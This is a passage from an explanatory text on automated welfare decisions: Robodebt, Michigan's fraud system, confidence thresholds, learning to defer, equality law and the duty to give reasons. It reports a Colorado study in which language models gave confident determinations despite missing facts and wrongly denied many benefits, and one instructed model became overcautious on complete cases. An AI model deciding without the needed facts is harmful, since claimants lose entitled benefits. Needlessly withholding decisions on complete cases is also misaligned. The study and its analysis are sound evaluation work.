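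A human officer made this decision, but the instructions left the officer little discretion. If two attempts to telephone Amato failed, the officer was to treat the averaged figures as accurate enough to establish a debt. The officer could use the earnings Amato had reported for each fortnight only if she verified them in conversation. That conversation never took place, so the instructions excluded the only evidence on file about the relevant fortnights.

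In September 2018 the department took her whole tax refund, $1,709.87. She learned of the debt from her accountant the following January. When she telephoned, a quality check showed that the department had used the wrong start date. The department reduced the debt to $2,504.42 but did not change the averaging.

Amato went to court in June 2019. A month later the department used its legal powers to ask her employer and her bank for records. The employer answered within a week and the bank within two. The records showed that she had been overpaid by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid by $486.64 across two others. The department waived the $1.48 and repaid what it had taken.

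Two requests for information had settled the matter, and the department could have sent them before it raised the debt. In its *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Amato, argued that the department's powers to request information showed that Parliament had not meant officials to rely on speculation. It also argued that the programme reversed the burden of proof, since former recipients had to show they had been entitled to money the department had already paid. That often meant finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes.

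The court never ruled on these arguments, because the government conceded two weeks after receiving them. It accepted that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were all unlawful, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). The penalty had even less support than the debt, since it required Amato to have been at fault in some way. Officials had reasoned that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme called this "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage reprinted by Self-Employed Australia.

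### How the error lasted four years

Murphy (2021) reports that the government unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion of debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The figures appear in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement of a class action over these debts. Automation made this scale possible by letting the agency raise more than 50 times as many potential debts as before, as Victoria Legal Aid notes, without a similar increase in the work of checking them.

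Officials had warnings from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the social security policy department advised that the law based payments on actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the Royal Commission's account of these events and adds that the government continued despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting averaging as proof of a debt.

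Individual appeals could not correct the scheme. In an interview for the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), law professor Terry Carney calculated that the tribunal dealt with just 0.05% of the unlawful debts. Many recipients were poor or ill, and some, like Amato, didn't know they had a debt. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that an agency's decisions are right.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. One was that people have ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before the agency refers it for recovery. Another was that the agency suspend recovery while a person disputes the debt, unless a statute expressly says otherwise. A later section covers the legislation on automated decisions that followed.

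Refunds did not undo the harm. In June 2026, Beach approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million, on top of the $112 million settlement approved in 2021. The new settlement includes compensation for people who suffered psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, where a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death. The last individually assessed payments are due by July 2028, more than a decade after some of the debts.

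### When averaging or guessing is allowed

Under the Federal Court's 2021 declaration, a debt decision was invalid if entitlement depended on fortnightly income and the government relied solely on averaged tax data to assume that a person had earned more than they reported. The government could still use averaging if it had evidence that the person probably earned a constant amount. For example, if a payslip showed a fixed salary all year, dividing the total by 26 would be a sensible way to find a fortnight's pay.

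The court faced a harder case in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (Thawley, Hespe and Kennett, 2025). Matthew Chaplin had received Youth Allowance in 2014 and 2015 while working casually. He had reported his after-tax pay instead of his pre-tax pay, apparently by mistake, so the department had certainly overpaid him. It knew what his employer had paid him and when. But the law counted income in the fortnight he earned it, and for some payments nobody could now establish whether he had earned the money in the fortnight he was paid or the one before.

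Chaplin argued that the department had to ignore those payments. Two of the three judges disagreed. They held that the department was reassessing what he had been entitled to, and that no reasonable official could be satisfied that he was entitled to an allowance calculated as if he had never received the money. The income counted in the fortnight when he received it, which produced a debt of $806.16. The third judge, Kennett, would have ignored the disputed income, because he asked what the department could prove if it sued for the debt.

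The majority's approach differs from Robodebt because the department had solid evidence that Chaplin's reports were wrong, whereas in Amato's case the averaged figure was the only sign of an error. The majority said that an agency should generally not reopen an entitlement without some basis for thinking the person had misreported. The remaining doubt in Chaplin's case was also much narrower, since each payment belonged to one of two neighbouring fortnights. Parliament has since changed the rules so that income can be spread across the relevant days, and this problem no longer arises.

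Kennett's approach would protect people from being disadvantaged by gaps in old records, including gaps caused by an agency waiting years to request them. The majority worried that it would reward someone who deliberately withheld the missing documents. An agency can avoid much of this dispute by asking while employers and claimants still have their records.

### Michigan and the finding of fraud

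Michigan's unemployment agency treated a missing reply as evidence for a more serious accusation. Its computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began operating in October 2013 and until August 2015 could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case.

A federal appeals court described the process, as claimants had alleged it, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The system searched for discrepancies, such as earnings that a claimant had not reported. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the claimant didn't respond within ten days, or gave answers that matched a preset pattern, the system recorded fraud. The questionnaire didn't explain the basis for the suspicion or give the claimant a chance to present evidence. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and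 collect the money from wages and tax refunds.

A discrepancy in earnings can be evidence of an overpayment, but fraud also requires intent. Someone may fail to report earnings because they misunderstood the form, or the employer's record may be wrong. An unanswered questionnaire is almost no evidence of which of these happened, especially if the claimant stopped using the agency's website after finding work.

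The agency later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings and found no fraud in about 93% of them. According to Afane and colleagues, over 20,000 people were falsely accused. Many lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered. In *Cahoo*, the appeals court allowed the claimants' due process case against agency officials to proceed.

Both agencies contacted people or tried to, so they formally offered a chance to respond. They went wrong in what they inferred when nobody replied. If a letter goes unanswered, an agency can look for a current address, ask the employer or put the case aside. It may sometimes have to decide on the evidence it has, but a missing reply adds very little to that evidence.

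### Language models that answer anyway

MiDAS followed fixed rules. A language model can read a whole file, so it might seem better able to notice that something is missing. Afane and colleagues tested this with Colorado's Department of Labor and Employment, which gave them access to its staff training guides.

The researchers wrote 250 questions about unemployment insurance. They left one to four critical facts out of 56% of the questions, so that the right response was to ask for more information. One question concerns a worker who quits when an employer cuts the hourly rate from $35 to $25, in an area where the job usually pays $32 to $38. The cut looks unreasonable, but under Colorado's rules it also matters whether the worker objected, and according to the guide, staff should consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's.

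All four systems received the relevant statutes and guidance. With a standard prompt, they decided 84% to 90% of the complete cases correctly, but on average they noticed that facts were missing in only 15% of the incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

The prompt probably accounts for some of this. The researchers told the systems to "provide clear determination" and did not mention that they could decline to decide. An official in a hurry might well write a similar prompt, so the result is still relevant to practice. The researchers then explicitly told three of the systems to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing and to name the facts they needed.

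| System and method | Complete cases correct | Incomplete cases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 84% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, explicit instructions | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3, standard prompt | 90% | 15% |
| Gemini 3, explicit instructions | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2, standard prompt | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2, explicit instructions | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM, standard prompt | 90% | 8% |
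| SPEC, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

The instructions made GPT 5.2 much better at spotting gaps, but also so cautious that its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on both complete and incomplete cases, though it still missed more than half of the gaps.

The researchers' own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes the search for gaps a separate task. After the software has retrieved the relevant law and guidance, the model works through three stages:

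1. It lists what the law and guidance require, without assessing the case.
2. It compares each item with the facts, quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks the item as unaddressed, and judges whether each gap could change the outcome.
3. It reviews the first two stages as a supervisor would, and can overturn their conclusions.

If a critical fact is still missing, SPEC identifies it and makes no decision. In the pay-cut case, an official would see that nobody had asked whether the worker objected. This is more useful than a low confidence score, which can prompt a referral but doesn't show the official what to ask.

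Much of the improvement comes from keeping the stages separate. Merging the second and third lowered the share of gaps recognised from 89% to 70%, and combining all three in a single pass lowered it to 75%. A model that checks its conclusion while reaching it seems to miss errors that a separate review would catch.

### What the Colorado figures can support

The mix of cases matters when comparing these methods. Afane and colleagues cite another study in which human adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of real claims, and suggest that SPEC's advantage would probably be larger in practice. That is true against the standard prompts, but the advantage nearly disappears against GPT 5.2 with explicit instructions.

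If 870 of 1,000 claims lacked a critical fact and the test results carried over, SPEC would mishandle about 96 incomplete claims and 14 complete ones, for an accuracy of 89%. The instructed GPT 5.2 would mishandle 87 incomplete claims and 42 complete ones, for an accuracy of 87%. A program that answered "more facts needed" to every claim would also be 87% accurate, even though it would pay no claims.

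Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between them. An agency needs to know how much harm a premature denial does compared with a needless request for documents, which may leave an eligible worker without income for weeks. SPEC is clearly better if the delay is nearly as harmful as the denial, but the more cautious system may be preferable if a premature denial is far worse.

The test cases are also tidier than real ones. The researchers made the gaps by removing facts from complete scenarios, while real files contain vague statements and conflicting accounts, and people may disagree about whether a fact matters. All the questions concern one state's unemployment law. The 15% average describes an earlier generation of models, since the makers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 have released more capable ones. These may do better, but greater general ability doesn't guarantee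 it. Afane and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, AbstentionBench, in which larger models were no better at declining to answer, and extra training in reasoning made models worse at it. The Colorado questions are public, so an agency can run them on the model it plans to use.

SPEC also accepts any statement in the file that nothing else contradicts. If Amato's file had contained both her reported earnings and the averaged $949.05, the method should have flagged the conflict and asked for evidence. If an earlier program had already replaced her figures with the average, the checklist would have shown a stated income for every fortnight and no gap. An agency that wants a model to detect missing facts has to give it the original records, with calculated figures labelled as estimates.

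## Systems that refer uncertain cases to a person

The checklist method in the Colorado test makes no decision when a critical fact is missing. Most prediction systems have no list of required facts and produce only a score, so an agency that wants difficult cases to reach a person usually selects them by the model's confidence in each score. This helps only if confidence is lower where the model is more often wrong, and if the person does better than the model on the referred cases.

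### Setting a confidence threshold

In selective prediction, a model decides a case only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and a person decides the rest. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether DWP overpaid a carer, confidence is the probability of the more likely answer. The model's confidence is therefore 0.9 whether the probability of an overpayment is 0.1 or 0.9.

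Chow's rule derives the threshold from the cost of a review. An agency can also start from an acceptable error rate and find the threshold that meets it with the highest coverage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) treats this as the central problem. The table shows the choice of threshold for 1,000 invented earnings alerts. Its last column assumes that officials wrongly decide a fifth of the cases referred to them.

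| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Model's mistakes | Selective risk | Cases referred | Mistakes by model and officials together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 150 | 15.0% | 0 | 150 |
| 0.70 | 80% | 72 | 9.0% | 200 | 112 |
| 0.85 | 60% | 28 | 4.7% | 400 | 108 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 600 | 128 |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. To draw one for a system that reads cervical smears, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) ranks the test cases by confidence and calculates the error rate for the top case, then the top two, and so on until every case is included.

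A low error rate means little unless the share of cases the system decided is also known. Doku tested a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways. When it decided every stay, it was right about 35% of the time. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, it was right 86% of the time but decided only 8% of the stays. With a threshold of 0.95, its accuracy reached 98.6%, but it would have left more than 99% of the stays to staff.

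The curve also omits mistakes made by the officials who decide the referred cases. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 more than halves the model's error rate but increases the total number of mistakes by 20. The change refers another 200 cases to officials, who get 40 of them wrong, whereas the model would have got 20 wrong.

### Comparing the model with the official

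Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model to take account of the mistakes the person will make, and called this learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem a more general form. In a simple version, every mistake counts as 1 and every referral costs c. The expected loss is

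L = E[(1 − r) × m + r × (h + c)]

where E is the average over all cases. For each case, r is 1 if the system refers it and 0 if the model decides it. The value of m is 1 if the model gets the case wrong, and h is 1 if the official does. The loss therefore includes the model's error when the model decides, and the official's error plus c when the system refers. It is lowest if the system refers a case only when the model's probability of error exceeds the official's probability of error plus c. An agency that regards some mistakes as worse than others can replace the 1s with figures such as the 10 and 2 in Ruth's case.

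Madras and colleagues proved that a fixed penalty for each referral, as in Chow's rule, is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every decision. A confidence threshold is then enough, because only the model's uncertainty varies. But officials find some cases harder than others, and these may not be the ones where the model is uncertain.

For example, a system receives alerts about 100 carers with seasonal jobs and 100 who have claimed care costs before. For the seasonal workers, the model is right 70% of the time and officials 65%, because the averaging rules confuse the officials. For the carers who have claimed care costs, the model is right 85% of the time and officials 98%, because the officials ask for receipts. Each referral carries a penalty of 0.05.

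With a confidence threshold of 0.8, officials decide the seasonal workers' cases and make 35 mistakes, while the model decides the cases of carers with care costs and makes 15. Referral adds 5, for a total loss of 55. With learning to defer, the model decides the seasonal workers' cases and makes 30 mistakes, while officials decide the carers' cases and make two. Referral again adds 5, for a total loss of 37.

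In a medical example from Madras and colleagues, a model may be poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, and so pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should classify them itself, even when it is uncertain.

A 30% error rate for seasonal workers is still bad, but the formula only chooses the better of two decision-makers. It has no term for training the officials or asking the carers for payslips. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) fill part of this gap in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* by letting the system choose both who receives a case and what extra information to obtain for them. Suppose a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, obtaining payslips adds 0.10, and consulting a specialist adds 0.08. An official who errs in 30% of cases without payslips and 5% with them has an expected loss of 0.15 if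 the system obtains them. A specialist who errs in 15% of cases without payslips has an expected loss of 0.23. Even if the specialist never erred with payslips, the loss would be 0.18, so the system should obtain the payslips and leave the case with the official.

An agency could try to get the same result by training the model first, estimating how often officials are right, and comparing the model's accuracy with theirs. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the model is simple. In their example, the expert handles the larger of two groups perfectly. A simple model trained on both groups compromises between them and does badly on each. If it is trained together with the referral rule, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces a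 similar argument to Cortes and colleagues, who contended in 2016 that confidence thresholds are generally suboptimal unless the model is already the best possible predictor.

Training for this loss is difficult because a small adjustment to a model usually leaves its number of mistakes unchanged, and so does not show how to improve it. Researchers therefore substitute a smoother loss and try to prove that minimising it leads to the right referrals. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) proved this for some systems that choose among several experts, which would let an agency combine referral with escalation to a specialist. One of their guarantees is that if the chosen type of model can make every decision and referral without loss, training will find a version that does. Such proofs concern the training method and assume that the data are sound.

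Madras and colleagues found it hard to obtain real decision-making data, so they simulated people who were accurate, biased or inconsistent. In these simulations, learning to defer made the combined decisions of the system and the person more accurate or fairer. The results do not show how the method performs with real officials. An agency would need its own records of what officials decided and whether they were right.

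### When confidence is misleading

A case that the model gets confidently wrong never reaches a person. Calibration is supposed to prevent this, but a model can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident about some people. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 in its answers about 1,000 carers. It is right about 828 of the 900 with regular pay and 72 of the 100 with irregular pay. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, but more than a quarter of its answers about carers with irregular pay are wrong. A system that refers only cases with confidence below 0.85 would not refer any of these carers to a person.

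Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that accuracy gaps between groups can widen when image and text classifiers answer only the cases they are most confident about. In a collection of celebrity photographs, raising the confidence required to answer lowered accuracy for the group on which the model was already worst, because its most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the most confident half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

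The likely cause is that models learn shortcuts. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to recognise the tube in an X-ray instead of the fluid. It then misses patients with fluid and no tube, who may still need treatment. A benefits model could make a similar mistake if it treated an earlier investigation as a sign of overpayment.

Confidence can also mislead when new cases differ from the training data, as they did when the tastes of Doku's film-raters shifted. Setting aside the quarter of predictions based on the fewest past ratings raised the typical error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.035. Doku then trained five versions of the model and set aside the quarter of predictions on which they disagreed most, which lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001. Disagreement between versions was a better signal, although the error rose at one step along the way.

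Before using a threshold, an agency can sort test cases into bands by confidence and check that accuracy rises from each band to the next. Doku found a fault this way in an advertising system, where people in the lowest band bought more often than those in the middle band. Replacing the hand-chosen weights with weights estimated from the data fixed the fault. The test cases should be newer than the training data and come from the process the agency will actually use, unlike the cases in HMRC's Child Benefit pilot.

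Missing outcomes are harder to detect. Mozannar and Sontag's method needs the correct outcome for every training case, but an agency learns the outcome only for people it investigates. The UK Department for Work and Pensions, for example, left about half of its Carer's Allowance alerts unexamined.

In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 500 alerts about employees and 500 about self-employed people. It investigates 400 of the employees and finds 300 overpayments, but investigates only 20 of the self-employed and finds 15. The overpayment rate among investigated cases is 75% in both groups. If every uninvestigated alert is recorded as a correct payment in the training data, the rate appears to be 60% for employees and 3% for the self-employed. The model will then estimate a 97% probability that a self-employed person was paid correctly, and a system that uses a confidence threshold will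 never refer such a case to a person.

If the agency instead leaves out the unexamined alerts, the model has only 20 self-employed people in its training data. Its predictions for almost all self-employed people may then be uncertain, and it may refer them in bulk. Even the 75% figure is doubtful if officials chose those 20 because they looked suspicious. Investigating a small random sample, including people the model would leave alone, would give the agency better evidence about both groups.

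### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

In the systems described so far, the model decides some cases by itself. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, consider decision support, where a person decides every case and the designer chooses what that person sees. They measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5, where the prediction is most uncertain, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 both give an entropy of about 0.72, so if the agency sets its threshold at 0.72, the system intervenes whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

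Under selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the official decides without it. Selective friction instead shows the official the prediction, with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain.

Entropy gives equal weight to the two possible errors, which is a drawback for decisions like Ruth's. When a wrongful suspension did five times as much harm as a continuing overpayment, a fallible review was worthwhile for probabilities between 0.69 and 0.89. At 0.85 the entropy is only 0.61, so the official would get no warning even though a review was the best choice. At 0.3 the official would get a warning, even though they should have left the payment alone. When one error does more harm than the other, an agency should place its warnings around the probabilities at which a warning could change the decision.

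One of the two case studies by Sargeant and colleagues is about Corvus IOM Case, a system West Yorkshire Police use to grade a person's likelihood of reoffending as low, medium or high. In its policy, the force treats the grade as decision support. It also recognises that women's offending often has different causes from men's, including violence against them, so a model trained mostly on men may misjudge women.

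The case study is hypothetical. A model predicts high or low risk, and a judge gives a strict sentence to people considered high risk and a light one to the rest. When the model abstains because its prediction is too uncertain, the judge gets no prediction. Nobody knows yet whether the person will reoffend, and the judge cannot predict it any better than the model can. A prediction that is right 70% of the time might still have helped.

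Under friction, the judge can agree or disagree with the flagged prediction. A judge who agrees with a prediction of high risk may be exercising sound judgement or deferring to the system despite the flag. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about a judge who overrides an uncertain prediction of low risk and passes a strict sentence. The judge may have information that the model lacks, but the flag may also give a prejudiced judge a reason to ignore a favourable prediction. A judge could also use the flag to override a prediction of high risk, although a later section reviews evidence that overrides do not reliably help disadvantaged groups.

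### A neutral threshold with unequal effects

A model often has fewer and poorer records about some groups, which makes its predictions about their members less certain. Suppose an agency sends 10% of 900 applicants from a well-documented group to manual review, and 30% of 100 applicants from a poorly documented one. The overall rate of 12% does not show that applicants from the second group are three times as likely to face a longer wait and a result that depends on which official handles the file. Sargeant and colleagues argue that women and people from racialised communities may face such a difference in predictions of reoffending.

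Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) prove in *The Margin Knows the Background* that a model with a single confidence threshold answers the same share of cases in every group, whatever the threshold, only if its confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. They tested three models, with a target of answering 80% of cases, on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, some placed against the wrong background. When confidence was the gap between a model's two highest scores, the share of cases answered in the worst-served group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. Using the highest score alone reduced the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but raised overall error by about 2 points.

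On a second set of photographs, that change narrowed the shortfall by at most 4 points and raised error in the worst group by 5 to 7. These results show that the choice of confidence measure affects which cases are referred, and that a measure that is fairer in one setting may not be fairer in another. Tests on photographs of birds cannot show how large the effect would be in a benefits office.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes that a system withhold an answer only when it has enough evidence to rule out both possible predictions, so that it doesn't refer people merely because their group is small. But a small group may rarely supply enough evidence to rule out either prediction, so its members could receive machine predictions based on very little evidence. Poorly documented groups can therefore be harmed by too few referrals as well as too many, as the confident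 errors that Jones and colleagues found also suggest.

### The case under the Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in Great Britain but mostly not in Northern Ireland, prohibits discrimination in services and public functions on grounds including sex, race and disability. Sargeant and colleagues present the first detailed analysis of how it applies to abstention and friction, but no court has yet tested their argument.

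They first consider direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Apart from narrow exceptions, it cannot be justified. They think an entropy threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, though they accept that the question is open. Entropy depends on factors such as data quality and the number of past cases, so its connection with race or sex is probably too loose.

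A claim of indirect discrimination is more plausible, and a court would consider it in stages. The claimant must first identify a "provision, criterion or practice" that the agency applies to everybody. A rule that withholds predictions above a certain entropy easily qualifies.

The claimant must then show that the rule puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues argue that being referred more often to a slower, less consistent process is enough. The claimant would need figures from the system in question, since research on other models shows only that a difference in referral rates is likely. Their argument is stronger where the agency could have removed the difference by calibrating the model properly.

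If the claimant succeeds so far, the agency can still defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Reducing wrong decisions against people is a legitimate aim, but the agency must show that withholding predictions reduces them, which it cannot do if its officials make more mistakes without the model. It must also explain why a less discriminatory measure would not achieve the same aim. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibration, thresholds set by group, and friction as alternatives.

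They find friction legally preferable because everyone goes through the same process and the official keeps all the information. This would make it harder for a claimant to show a disadvantage and easier for the agency to show that the measure was proportionate. Friction could still be unlawful if, in a particular agency, the flags led officials to override favourable predictions mainly for one group.

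Schedule 3 to the Act excludes judicial functions from the rules on services and public functions, so a claim based on this argument would be more straightforward against a benefits department or a police force than over a judge's sentence.

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that the force had breached this duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The claimant did not have to prove that it was. On this reasoning, an agency should ask a supplier how well a model is calibrated for different groups before buying it, and keep checking afterwards. An agency that has never counted its referrals by group would find it hard to show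 that it had met the duty.

### Can the difference be removed?

Recalibration helps when a model's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. If it reports 0.7 for a group but is right 90% of the time, correcting the figure will remove many unnecessary referrals. But if the records only allow the model to be right 70% of the time, even a perfectly calibrated model will keep referring the group. The agency then needs better records, or has to get the missing facts from the people concerned. Calibration is also hard to check for small groups. If a model is right about 80 people in a sample of 100, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 72% to 88%.

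Jones and colleagues got better results by training for similar accuracy across groups before applying any threshold. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy for every group. This method requires the agency to know each person's group during training, and many agencies don't collect that information.

Another reply is that people benefit from the extra human attention that referral gives them. Ruth would certainly benefit if an official asked about her receipts while DWP continued to pay her. Sargeant and colleagues accept that an unaided human decision is the normal standard in criminal justice, so it seems odd to call receiving one a disadvantage. They answer that whether it is a disadvantage depends on how good the unaided decision is.

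An agency can use the learning-to-defer formula to check whether referral helps a particular group. If the model misjudges 30% of the group's cases and officials misjudge 20%, referring 100 cases prevents ten mistakes. If officials misjudge 35%, because they know little about the group or are prejudiced against it, referral adds five. Madras and colleagues conclude that a less biased model should then refer the group less often. The wait for an official also matters, especially for an applicant with no income. An agency can't assume that referral helps a group until it has measured its officials' mistakes and delays for that group.

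Using different thresholds for different groups would even out referral rates but might increase the model's errors. Suppose a model decides 90% of cases in a large group but only 60 of the 100 cases in a small one, and gets three of those 60 wrong. To reach 90% in the small group, it must decide another 30 cases about which it is less confident. If it gets eight of those wrong, its error rate in the small group rises from 5% to 12%. The people in those 30 cases gain only if officials would have made more than eight mistakes, or would have taken so long that a quick answer is worth the extra risk.

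Sargeant and colleagues list group thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives, but these thresholds also raise a legal difficulty because they depend directly on a person's sex or race. If such a threshold leaves that person worse off, it looks much more like direct discrimination than an entropy rule does, and greater accuracy would not justify it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more willing to accept a distinction by sex in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The case concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The state argued that its corrections department compared each offender's score with those of people of the same sex, because men and women reoffend at different rates. The court held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate and did not violate due process. It did not decide whether the practice violated the constitutional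 guarantee of equal protection, because Loomis had not raised that claim.

### The warnings in State v. Loomis

Sargeant and colleagues admit that nobody has shown whether selective friction improves decisions. They treat *Loomis* as a partial parallel because the court let judges see COMPAS scores but required the scores to come with warnings.

The judge who sentenced Loomis had ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his history and risk tools that suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The state Supreme Court upheld the sentence because it had support apart from the score. In the opinion, reproduced by California Courts (2024), it held that a score may be relevant to matters such as the conditions of supervision, but may not determine whether an offender can safely remain in the community. It also required any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to warn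 the judge that:

- the developer treats the method as proprietary and has not disclosed how it weighs the factors;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk;
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

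The court separately cautioned judges that the scores rest on group data and can't identify a particular high-risk individual.

These warnings add the same friction to every case. The text is identical whether a defendant's score is close to a boundary or far from it, so it doesn't help the judge identify which scores to doubt. The warnings also give no guidance on how much less weight a score deserves. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because few judges can evaluate such a tool and a number tends to influence people once they have seen it.

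Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's approach in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* by asking 878 Americans with jury experience to judge 50 past cases whose outcomes were known. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants did not get better at identifying defendants who reoffended within two years. Plainer wording made no real difference, and neither did telling participants that the predictions were not very accurate.

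The experimenters then added feedback, rewards for correct answers and strong graphical warnings. These changes made participants follow the advice less often, but mainly when it was closer to the truth.

The participants were not judges, and the warnings did not distinguish between certain and uncertain predictions. Flags that appear only on doubtful cases might work better, since they show people where to be careful. To test this, an agency could randomly assign uncertain cases to officials who see the prediction alone, the prediction with a flag, or no prediction. It could then compare the groups' mistakes and overrides, using cases whose outcomes it has established independently.

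## The duty to give reasons

After weighing the flag and whatever Ruth has sent in, the official has to tell her what DWP has decided and why. The duty to give reasons is an authority's legal obligation to state the facts and law its decision is based on. It matters for restraint because an official who tries to write the reasons may find that the file doesn't contain any.

### Where the duty comes from

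Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to good administration, which includes an obligation on the administration to give reasons for its decisions. The article binds EU institutions and agencies, not national benefits offices. The Court of Justice treats good administration as a general principle that national authorities must also respect when they apply EU law. For most national decisions, however, the duty to give reasons comes from national legislation.

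Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires a written or electronic decision to include the main facts and legal grounds. If the authority had discretion, it should also give the considerations that guided it. The authority may omit reasons from a decision issued by automated means, but only if the circumstances of the case do not call for them. Danish authorities may use standard wording as long as the reasons are true and specific to the case. French law requires written reasons for many kinds of unfavourable decision. A French authority that bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm must generally also disclose this and explain the algorithm's rules if the person asks.

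In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency that denies a written application to briefly state its grounds. After a formal hearing, the agency must give findings and reasons on every material issue. The Act doesn't cover state agencies, which run many benefit programmes, but the constitutional guarantee of due process does. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court required a state to give welfare recipients detailed reasons before a hearing, and to state the reasons and evidence for its decision afterwards.

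English common law, which judges develop case by case, recognises no general duty to give reasons. The House of Lords confirmed this in *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), but held that fairness entitled prisoners serving mandatory life sentences to know why the minister had set their minimum term. Many statutes and regulations also impose specific duties. Regulations from 1999 that apply to Ruth's benefit require DWP either to include reasons in its notice or to tell her that she has a month to ask for them. Where English law requires reasons, they must be intelligible and deal with the main points in dispute.

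### What reasons are for

Writing reasons can make a decision more careful. An official who has to complete the sentence "we deducted £… for the cost of care" needs to find out what Ruth paid, which they could skip if they only had to enter £166.60 in a box.

Reasons also help people decide whether to challenge a decision. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, cites a Court of Justice ruling that people need enough information to judge whether going to court is worthwhile. If the notice shows Ruth that DWP made no deduction for care, she can send the receipts. If it shows that DWP did make one, she may avoid a pointless appeal.

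Courts also need reasons, because judges reviewing a decision usually ask whether the authority applied the right rule and considered the relevant facts, which is hard to determine from the outcome alone.

The duty to give reasons also has a drawback. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a study of US law, Caputo (2026) argues that courts check records and reasons because they often cannot judge the substance of a technical decision, and that agencies respond by producing paperwork that will survive review. His main example is a recent change to one number in an air quality standard, which took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble. A benefit notice is far simpler, but officials could protect themselves in a similar way by adding standard paragraphs that would satisfy a judge without helping the claimant.

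### Explaining a score and justifying a decision

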